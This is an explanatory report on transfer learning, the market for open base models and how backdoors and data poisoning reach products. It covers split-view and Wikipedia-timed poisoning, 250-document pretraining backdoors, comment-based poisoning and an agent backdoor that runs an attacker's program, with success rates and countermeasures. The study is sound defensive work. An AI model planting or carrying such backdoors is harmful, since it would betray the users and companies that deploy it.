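| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

*Scores are average precision, from 0 to 100.*

On the full dataset, the model trained from scratch was still behind the pretrained one after 180,000 steps, scoring 36.8 against 40.3, and matched it only after about 500,000. With 1,000 images, training from scratch never caught up, even after He and colleagues raised its score to 5.4 by tuning the settings in its favour.

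These results fit the idea that pretraining makes up for missing task data, but 10,000 images is not a general threshold. On another dataset, PASCAL VOC, a detector trained from scratch on 15,000 images scored 77.6, against 82.7 with pretraining. Kaiming He and colleagues suspect that this is because the dataset has only about two labelled objects per image instead of seven. A hospital would have to find its own threshold by training the same network with and without pretraining.

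Recent tests of whether pretraining helps have had mixed results. *EMG-FM-Bench* (2026) fine-tuned models for muscle signals on 19 datasets and compared them with the same designs trained from scratch. Pretraining helped some designs a lot and others a little, and several did worse with it. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (2026) found no consistent benefit from starting with a pretrained language model when predicting the next step in a process.

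*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) trained language models from scratch, without pretraining, on large sets of worked examples in mathematics or code. The models trailed fully pretrained ones by only 8 to 20% on the subject they were trained on. However, they did poorly on the other subject, so a test on the training subject alone would miss much of what pretraining had contributed.

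Chen and colleagues found a pattern that seems to contradict the transfer formula. In their brain-wave tests, the average gain from pretraining was 0.4% with 2% of the labelled data and 8.2% with all of it. One explanation is that the formula measures how much data pretraining is worth, while the tests measure accuracy. If neither the pretrained model nor one trained from scratch can learn the task from a handful of examples, their accuracy will be similar, however much data the pretraining would be worth later. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough labelled examples before it can use its pretrained features on the new task.

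More pretraining does not always help. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that the amount of pretraining data affected performance on vision tasks more than model size or the amount of fine-tuning data. But in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion weights. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (pieces of words) scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to change as pretraining continues.

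The pretraining method also matters. For *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) trained over 120 models on heart recordings. On outside datasets, models pretrained without diagnostic labels used additional data up to 16 times as efficiently as those pretrained with labels, judging by the exponents of the fitted curves.

These findings make training from scratch worth testing for a company with ample data. It takes more computing, but it keeps outsiders' pretrained weights out of the product.

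### A limit on error after a domain shift

In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do after a domain shift, such as a move from one hospital's slides to another's. For any classifier *h*,

target error(*h*) ≤ source error(*h*) + *D* + λ

The *source error* is the share of examples the model gets wrong on data like its training data, here slides from the first hospital. The *target error* is the share it gets wrong on slides from the second hospital.

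*D* measures the distance between the source and target data, based on how often the available classifiers disagree with each other. Each pair of classifiers has one disagreement rate on source data and another on target data, and *D* is the largest gap between these two rates for any pair. If one pair disagrees on 2% of the first hospital's slides and 12% of the second's, and no pair has a larger gap, *D* is 10 percentage points. Many papers write this term as half of the HΔH-divergence.

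The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the set can achieve. If the best one gets 1% of slides wrong at the first hospital and 3% at the second, λ is 4%. A classifier with a source error of 3% would then have a target error of at most 3 + 10 + 4 = 17%.

The proof compares *h* with *h*\*, the classifier with the lowest total error. On target data, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most *D* higher on target data than on source data. On source data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the limit.

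The limit assumes the same task in both places, so it covers a change of scanner but not the step from classifying photographs to finding tumours. If the two hospitals label the same kind of tissue differently, λ is large. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring this mismatch usually takes some labelled target data. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that *D* is also hard to estimate, because it depends on the worst pair of classifiers. A large neural network can fit almost any pattern, so *D* may be close to 100% and the limit useless.

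It also does not protect against a backdoor. Suppose the target data consists of tumour slides with an attacker's trigger. A backdoored classifier and a clean one could agree on almost every ordinary slide but disagree on almost every slide with the trigger, which puts *D* near 100%. If only 1 in 10,000 target slides has the trigger, those slides can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the average error, however dangerous each mistake is.

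### Why unexercised behaviour persists

Training changes a weight only if the change would affect the error on the training examples. Suppose a tumour classifier has only two inputs. The first, *x*<sub>1</sub>, measures how crowded the cells are. The second, *x*<sub>2</sub>, is 1 if the slide image has a small coloured square in the corner and 0 if not. The classifier computes *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> and outputs "tumour" if the result is high enough. An attacker has set *w*<sub>2</sub> to −10, so the square pushes the output towards "no tumour".

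For each training example, the usual method changes the second weight by

change in *w*<sub>2</sub> = −(learning rate) × (prediction − correct answer) × *x*<sub>2</sub>

None of the hospital's slides has the square, so *x*<sub>2</sub> is always 0 and no training step changes *w*<sub>2</sub>, which stays at −10.

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) argue that training a linear model of any size can move its weights only in directions that the training inputs cover. If the hospital trains such a model directly on 2,000 images of 150,528 values each, the weights stay unchanged in at least 148,528 independent directions. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) show the same for the encoder of a two-layer linear network.

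In a deep network, the backdoor is less completely protected from fine-tuning. Ordinary and triggered slides pass through many of the same weights, so fine-tuning may disrupt the backdoor by accident. Many training methods also shrink all weights a little at each step. But clean data contains no examples on which the backdoor causes a mistake, so training doesn't specifically push the network to remove it.

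The new final layer may also use an inherited feature differently, so the feature can survive while its effect on the output changes. Across ten datasets, Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with training only a new final layer on a frozen encoder. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar data (85% vs. 83%) but less accurate after a domain shift (59% vs. 66%). It had changed the features of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones, and the final layer had adjusted to the changed features.

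A fine-tuned model can keep ordinary biases from its pretrained base, as well as some deliberately planted backdoors. Salman and colleagues studied one such bias in ImageNet models, which associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls. They fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles with no tennis ball class, and then pasted a round yellow shape onto the test images. The shape shifted the fine-tuned model's predictions but not those of a model trained from scratch. The bias persisted whether they froze the encoder or fine-tuned the whole model.

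Fine-tuning can also hide an ability without removing it. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used small artificial tasks so that they could inspect a model's internal workings. They found that fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities, and that a few more training steps on a related task could restore an ability that had apparently been lost. If the wrapper is a safeguard, later fine-tuning can remove it.

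Training data that brings out the unwanted behaviour can correct it. In the two-input example, the hospital could add the square to slides with and without tumours, keeping the correct labels. The classifier would then make mistakes because of *w*<sub>2</sub>, and training would push the weight back towards zero. Salman and colleagues tried this on a real network by adding a planted trigger evenly across the classes of the new data. Full fine-tuning removed the trigger's effect, but retraining only the final layer did not fully remove it.

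Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, similarly corrected inherited biases with fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data, often with little loss of performance. They knew which biases to correct, such as a link between the task and a sensitive attribute. A hospital can check for known problems like these, but it usually doesn't know what trigger an attacker has chosen.

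## How companies build products on pretrained models

In 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave a tutorial titled *Nuts and Bolts of Building Applications using Deep Learning*. He predicted that transfer learning would be the next driver of commercial success in machine learning after supervised learning, the standard method of training on labelled examples. He drew the forecast on a whiteboard as a chart with unlabelled axes, so it is unclear how much growth he expected or by when. The blog post *Transfer Learning* reproduces the chart and notes that companies made little use of transfer learning at the time.

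According to the post, the forecast was plausible because labelled data was expensive and models often failed in conditions unlike their training data. It also predicted that unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, would have little commercial effect in the foreseeable future. Both helped Ng's forecast come true, because language models learn from unlabelled text and developers now use reinforcement learning to turn them into products.

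Jensen Huang (2026), chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, says in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that more than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face to find, customise or deploy models. In its Spring 2026 report, Hugging Face (2026) counted verified accounts from over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Neither figure shows how many of these companies do any training. Many businesses simply pay for access to a finished model and write instructions for it.

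Those finished models also go through general pretraining and then more specialised training by their developers. Ng was clearly right if that counts as transfer learning, but the evidence is more mixed if only customers' own adaptation counts. OpenAI is now closing the service that let its customers adapt its models.

### One pretraining run, many products

Pretraining is a large cost that many products can share. If pretraining costs *P*, adaptation costs *a* and *n* products use the same base model, the average training cost per product is

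*P*/*n* + *a*

Suppose pretraining costs $50 million and each adaptation costs $50,000. Across 1,000 products, the average cost per product is $100,000, whereas a company that trained its own base model would pay over $50 million. A company that downloads an open-weight model usually doesn't pay its share of the pretraining cost, so the developer has to recover the money another way, such as by selling hosted access. Nvidia has released more than 500 models on Hugging Face, and as a chipmaker it benefits when more people run models.

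Adaptation also reduces labelling costs. According to *The State of Transfer Learning in NLP*, a pretrained language model often needs only a tenth as many labelled examples, or fewer, to match a model trained from scratch. If a hospital pays $2 to label each medical report, labelling 2,000 reports instead of 20,000 cuts the cost from $40,000 to $4,000.

When a product is heavily used, the cost of running its model can matter more than the cost of training it. A small adapted model may do one job well enough to replace a large general one. Hugging Face describes models that handle search, tagging and document processing with hundreds of millions of weights. The median size of open models downloaded in 2025 was 406 million weights, while a minority of very large models raised the mean to 20.8 billion.

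### Composer 2

Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, launched a programming model called Composer 2 in March 2026. It had been selling access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic while competing with both companies' own programming tools. Having its own model gave Cursor more control over its costs.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor chose a base model. Cursor tested how well candidates predicted its own code, how much they knew about programming and how well they kept track of a changing state. It also considered how efficiently each model would run. It chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion weights. Kimi K2.5 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. It uses 32 billion, or about 3%, so it takes much less computation to run than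 a model of the same size that uses all its weights.

Cursor then continued the pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code. Most of this training used passages of about 32,000 tokens. A shorter stage extended the length to 256,000 tokens so that the model could work with more of a program at once, and a final stage used examples of specific coding tasks. To check whether this training helped, Cursor tried three amounts of it on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and followed each with the same reinforcement learning. Versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning went on to earn higher rewards.

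In the reinforcement learning stage, Cursor trained Composer 2 on programming problems in a close copy of its own product. The model attempted each problem several times, and training changed its weights to make the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. Cursor let every weight change, so this was full fine-tuning rather than LoRA. Composer 2's average result and its best result from several attempts both improved, which suggests that it learned to solve additional problems and became more reliable on those it could already solve.

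The training also shaped how the model behaved as a product. Cursor rewarded good coding style and clear communication, and penalised faults such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. To make the model quick on easy requests, it also subtracted a penalty for effort:

penalty = ((1 + *kx*)<sup>1−*q*</sup> − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

Here *x* combines the amount of text, the number of tool calls and the number of turns, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, for example, the first 3 units of effort take away 2 points, and the next 5 units take away another 2. Wasted effort therefore loses more points on a short task than on a long one.

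| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench | Price of a sample job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the base | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) | – |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 | $0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) | $7.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) | $4.00 |

*Scores are percentages from Cursor's report, with the developers' own figures in brackets. The sample job has 1 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, at March 2026 list prices.*

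Composer 2 came close to the leading models of the time at a much lower price, although the faster version, which Cursor made the default, would cost $2.25 for the same job. How much the extra training helped depends on the test. Composer 2 beat its base model by 25 points on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software, it beat Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5 by less than a point. CursorBench tasks are private, so they are unlikely to have leaked into training data, but outsiders can't check the scores. Cursor also trained the model in nearly the same setting it used for the test.

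Cursor's launch announcement did not mention that its new coding model was built on Kimi. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), this became public only after Kimi employees examined the model. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base of the next model. Cursor had a commercial licence through its hosting partner, Fireworks AI. The Decoder suspects that Cursor kept quiet to avoid admitting that it could not build a leading model from scratch.

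Cursor employee Lee Robinson estimated that roughly a quarter of the training behind Composer 2 came from its base model, Kimi K2.5, and that Cursor did the rest. He probably meant a share of the computing, in which case Cursor used about three times as much as it took to train Kimi K2.5. Most companies that adapt a pretrained model use far less computing than its original training took.

Even so, the estimate is weak evidence of how much of Kimi's behaviour remains in Composer 2. Cursor's training was almost entirely about programming, and a backdoor that none of the training examples triggered could have survived. Each training step also changed the weights so little that Cursor could compress the changes to a few gigabytes, although small changes add up over a long training run.

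### The market for base models

Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news article on the company's Fall 2026 report. Users added about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of the year, counting models, datasets and small applications. On some tests, the best open models match the scores of leading closed models two to five months later, and for some uses they cost about a tenth as much.

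Many models on the hub are *derivatives*, which users have made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing other models. Constellation Research quotes the counts from Hugging Face's Summer 2026 report, published on 14 August.

| Source of the base model | Derivatives on the hub |
|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 151,448 |
| Google | 82,506 |
| Meta, all models | about 58,000 |
| Meta, Llama models only | about 32,000 |

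*The Meta figures follow from the report's statement that Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as Meta and 4.7 times as many as Llama.*

Developers were publishing 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. At that rate the total would have passed 170,000 by late November, which agrees with the Fall figure. Other counts are higher. Alibaba claimed over 300,000 derivatives in a statement to Fortune (2026), and in March Hugging Face's own number rose from 113,000 to over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. The counts include compressed copies that do the same job as the original, so they overstate the number of different products, but they also miss products that companies keep on their own servers.

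Downloads are even more concentrated. In the Spring report, the 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. By August, according to theCUBE Research, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* covers only the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. Within that group, the small sentence encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 255 million downloads, or 9.1% of the total, and the top ten models together had 24.8%.

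Download counts are a poor measure of use. Automated testing systems may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a company can download a large model once and serve millions of customers. Friedman warns against treating download shares as shares of computing expenditure. Still, the figures show that most downloads lead back to a small number of files.

Many of the popular base models are now Chinese. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, then widened their lead. Its measures included downloads, derivatives and use through hosting services. Cursor's choice of Kimi was not unusual. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes large Chinese models as crucial tools for many American startups that want to fine-tune a leading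 model of their own.

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the model hub, for $12.93 billion. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report summarised in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

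Nvidia calls itself the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, so after the purchase one company would supply many base models and also run the site that distributes them. Nvidia could improve security by signing models on Hugging Face, as it already does on its own hub, but a fault in its systems could then affect more of the supply chain.

### Downloading the weights or renting the training

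A company that downloads an open-weight model can keep using the same version indefinitely, examine the weights, and check the file against the published hash. But it must provide the computers and staff to train and run the model, and decide for itself whether the source is trustworthy.

With a closed model, the customer uploads examples, the provider fine-tunes the model, and the customer pays to use the fine-tuned model. The customer never receives the weights. This removes the risk of downloading an altered copy from a hub, but the customer can't inspect the base model and depends on the provider to keep it running.

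OpenAI is withdrawing from the fine-tuning business in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new training jobs after 6 January 2027, but their existing models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models.

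In April 2026 OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down several older models, including fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, on 23 October. It recommended GPT-5.4 mini as the new base for customers using GPT-3.5 Turbo. A customer that switches has to repeat its tests, and also its training if it still wants a fine-tuned model. It will not be able to do that training at OpenAI after 6 January.

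Other companies still offer fine-tuning as a service. Tinker, from the American startup Thinking Machines, lets customers control the training while it supplies the computers. The models it originally offered were all open-weight, so customers can know exactly which base they are adapting. The large cloud providers also still sell fine-tuning. A hospital without its own GPUs could use such a service, but it would have to trust the provider with its training data, in addition to trusting the base model's developer.

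### Whether prompting can replace fine-tuning

A company can often adapt a language model without changing its weights. It can write a *prompt*, which contains instructions and perhaps worked examples, and include it with every request. With *retrieval*, software also searches the company's documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. A hospital assistant, for example, could look up the current drug guidelines before each answer.

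This is usually the easier way to start. When the guidelines change, the hospital replaces a document instead of training the model again. When a better model comes out, the hospital can try its existing prompt on it the same day. Models become outdated quickly. According to Hugging Face, interest in a new open model usually peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average. A company that spends two months fine-tuning may find that a newer general model already does the job better.

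Composer 2 offers some evidence for both fine-tuning and prompting. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 on CursorBench when Cursor tested it with the tools and instructions of Cursor's own product. Further training raised the score to 61.3, probably far more than rewriting the prompt could have. But GPT-5.4 scored 63.9 in the same setting without any training by Cursor, so a company that wanted only the highest score would have done better to prompt the strongest model. Fine-tuning gave Cursor a similar score at a fraction of the price.

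Long prompts also add to the cost of every request. If a prompt contains 5,000 tokens of instructions and examples, 1 million requests add 5 billion input tokens. Those tokens would cost $12,500 at GPT-5.4's March price of $2.50 per million, though discounts for repeated text can reduce that. A fine-tuned model may need only a short prompt because it has already learned the instructions. But for only 1,000 requests, the saving would be $12.50, too little to justify training.

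Some companies also want control. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that a technology company should not hand its core abilities to a black-box service it doesn't control. Hugging Face benefits if customers agree. The same article cites figures from Vercel, a web hosting platform, where open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026. This shows demand for open models, but many of those requests may have gone to models that nobody had fine-tuned.

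Prompting is likely to replace fine-tuning for tasks that mostly involve giving a capable language model the right information. It is less likely to replace fine-tuning for high-volume work or for specialised inputs such as tissue slides, which CLIP classified poorly when users only described the classes in words.

A product that uses prompting or retrieval still depends on its base model. Neither method changes the model's weights, so any backdoor in them remains. Retrieval can also bring the backdoor's trigger into the prompt if an attacker puts it in one of the documents.

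### Many products with one point of failure

Suppose 1,000 companies each use a different base model, and each base has an independent 1% chance of containing a backdoor. About ten products will probably be affected, and there is almost no chance that more than 50 will be. If all 1,000 companies use the same base, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no product is affected and a 1% chance that every product is.

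The real risk is unlikely to stay at 1%. An attacker has more to gain from tampering with a popular base model, but defenders can also justify examining it more thoroughly. If 200 models account for half of all downloads, carefully inspecting those 200 would cover a lot of use. Alibaba has also published more than 460 Qwen models, so tampering with one would affect only the models derived from it.

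Checking Alibaba's original model is not enough if a company downloads a version of it from another account it knows little about. The third-largest source of derivatives in the Summer report was Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed models and versions prepared for fine-tuning. Independent developers accounted for 39% of all downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, and Hugging Face notes that many of them compress, adapt and redistribute base models.

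Even a company that knows which pretrained model its product uses usually can't examine the data that model was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Some developers outside that group do release their data, such as a Swiss public consortium that published its model with the data and training code.

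Customers may not know which pretrained model a product is built on. Cursor reportedly had more than a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers when it launched Composer 2, which was built on Kimi K2.5. If researchers had announced a backdoor in Kimi K2.5 that day, those customers would have had no reason to think the warning applied to them.

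## Poisoning the data used for pretraining and for adaptation

An attacker who can't access a model's weights may still be able to change its training data. Most pretraining data comes from public websites, where outsiders can alter some of it, though a single attacker will usually control only a tiny share. A company's adaptation data is harder to access, but there is so little of it that a few bad examples can affect the model.

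### Altering a public dataset

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how cheaply an outsider could buy expired domains that appear in a dataset of web addresses and captions, and replace the images hosted there. They call this *split-view poisoning*, because people who download the dataset later get different images from those its publisher saw.

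"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that in 2023 an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 41,000 of its 408 million images, for $60. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without supplying any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

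Poisoning a small share of the training data can be enough to compromise models like CLIP, which learn to match images with their captions. If many images with the same small pattern have captions about dogs, the model learns to associate the pattern with dogs. Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis tested this attack in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), on datasets of 3 million and 15 million captioned images. None of their poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images. According to Carlini and colleagues, attacks of this kind often need only 0.01% of the data, or 300 images out of 3 million. *CleanCLIP* (2023) describes a way to repair poisoned image-text models, and its experiments used 1,500 poisoned images out of 3 million.

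Buying domains gives an attacker less control, because the captions stay the same. Carlini and colleagues therefore chose images whose captions already suited the attack and replaced 1,000 of them, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on this copy put a chosen picture into the attacker's class in 60% of attempts. Attacks meant to make an image filter reject a chosen picture as indecent worked more than 90% of the time.

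Wikipedia is vulnerable to a different attack because language-model developers train on periodic snapshots of it, and outsiders can predict when Wikipedia will copy each article. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a harmful edit made shortly before an article is copied stays in the snapshot even after they correct the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English articles this way. The estimate doesn't account for bans and limits on rapid editing, which would probably reduce it.

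Both attacks have fairly simple countermeasures. The publisher of a dataset can counter split-view poisoning by listing a hash of every image, so that users can discard any image that has changed. Six of the datasets now include these hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added the check to the most popular download tool. For Wikipedia, they proposed holding each snapshot back for a day and applying corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. A one-day delay would catch about 90% of the edits that volunteers eventually undo, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

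Hash checks can reject a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the hashes would have discarded 62% of the available images, even though many had probably just been resized or saved in another format. As with model files, hashes don't protect against tampering that happened before they were recorded, and they can't help with a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original.

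### Which poisoned behaviours outlast later training

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model on examples of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. This might remove whatever an attacker planted. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained them in both of these ways on clean data.

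| Poisoned behaviour | Needs a trigger | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Persisted, for up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Persisted; above 1 billion weights, models leaked more than clean models did under a known extraction attack |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in harmful answers |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

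Safety training may have removed the third behaviour because it teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the poisoned examples differed from those requests only by the trigger. Even so, the trigger often made the poisoned models incoherent. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that more capable models might learn the full behaviour.

Gibberish was the easiest behaviour to plant, and it persisted when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, or 1 million out of 100 billion. A filter for improbable text could catch many of these documents, and a filter for toxic language could catch some of the harmful conversations. Product comparisons and repeated prompts look like ordinary English, so most filters would probably let them through. The bias planted by the product comparisons is the only one of the four behaviours that affects every user who asks about the subject.

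Zhang, Rando and colleagues recommend that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own pretraining data at several doses. Developers could then check which backdoors remain in the finished model, and test detection methods on backdoors whose triggers they know.

### About 250 documents for models of every size tested

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needed nearly the same number of poisoned samples for large models as for small ones. Large models train on more data, so they would be harder to poison if the attacker needed a fixed percentage of it. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

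They pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The main runs used about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a rare trigger string, then gibberish. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

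Souly and colleagues measured success by *perplexity*, which is higher when the tokens in a text are less probable. At a perplexity of 100, a typical token has a probability of 1%. They considered the attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by over 200 at the end of training for every model size.

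The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The next table compares this amount with what an attacker would need if the poisoned share had to stay at 0.0035%.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
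| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

Poisoning 0.0035% of a hypothetical 15-trillion-token dataset would take 312,500 documents. It is unknown whether 250 documents would still be enough at that size, which is far larger than any Souly and colleagues tested. But if the number needed stays roughly constant, a larger dataset helps the attacker, because it draws on more websites where they could place those documents.

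Clean data may dilute the attack so little partly because almost none of it contains the trigger. Training on examples without the trigger does not directly remove the association, as with the unused weight in the earlier two-input example. Larger models also tend to need fewer examples to learn, which could offset any dilution.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, on data that included poisoned documents, which switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

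The study shows that a backdoor can get into a model during pretraining, but provides less evidence about whether it would reach a finished product. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and training on about 2,000 German questions with English answers then almost eliminated it. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, and a developer facing an unknown attacker would not. Gibberish and a change of language are also simple behaviours, and something more complicated may need more examples.

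### Getting poison through the data pipeline

The figure of 250 includes only documents that reach the training set, and most web text never does. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of an attacker's text would reach the training set if it were posted as comments on other people's websites. They inserted the comments into stored copies of web pages, so that no real site was affected, and ran the pages through the tools used to prepare Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset.

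About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for format, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page would succeed was therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. Automated posting makes such numbers possible, but many sites have protections that the simulation could not measure. Other developers' filters may also let through a larger or smaller share of the pages.

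The filters removed most of the poison because they remove most web pages, and they seem to have been poor at detecting it. Pages with their natural comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%. Deduplication, which deletes repeated documents, had no effect, probably because each comment was on a different page. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Such rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about products survived. Advertisements were a poor way to plant poison because text extraction drops their content.

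Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive copies of a page to find suspicious additions. Website owners can help by requiring an account or limiting how fast people post. These measures make an attack harder, but they leave little room for error if a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack to succeed. A filter that catches 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents still lets 250 through.

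Graf and colleagues also tested the effect of such comments by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data in which 0.1% of the tokens favoured one company over a rival. The largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, these figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

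In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that larger models retained more of the effect of a different kind of poison. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights, then trained them as *agents* that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. They poisoned only the pretraining data, but the backdoor survived three further stages of training on clean data.

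| Weights | Ordinary folder name as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

*Share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned.*

Counting the attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes it look more reliable than it is. An agent with an independent 8% chance of running the command on each attempt would have about a 93% chance of running it at least once. But one success may be enough for an attacker, and a busy agent could encounter the same folder name many times.

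The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference, which ordinary fine-tuning conversations may well affect. Hu and colleagues planted a reaction to text that probably seldom appeared in their fine-tuning data. The largest models in both studies were small by current standards, so the trends may not continue in larger models.

The agent backdoor needed far more than 250 documents to work well. A 0.1% share of the data was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string as trigger, the 4-billion-weight agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. A small number of documents may therefore be enough to plant a simple behaviour, but not to make a complicated one survive reliably.

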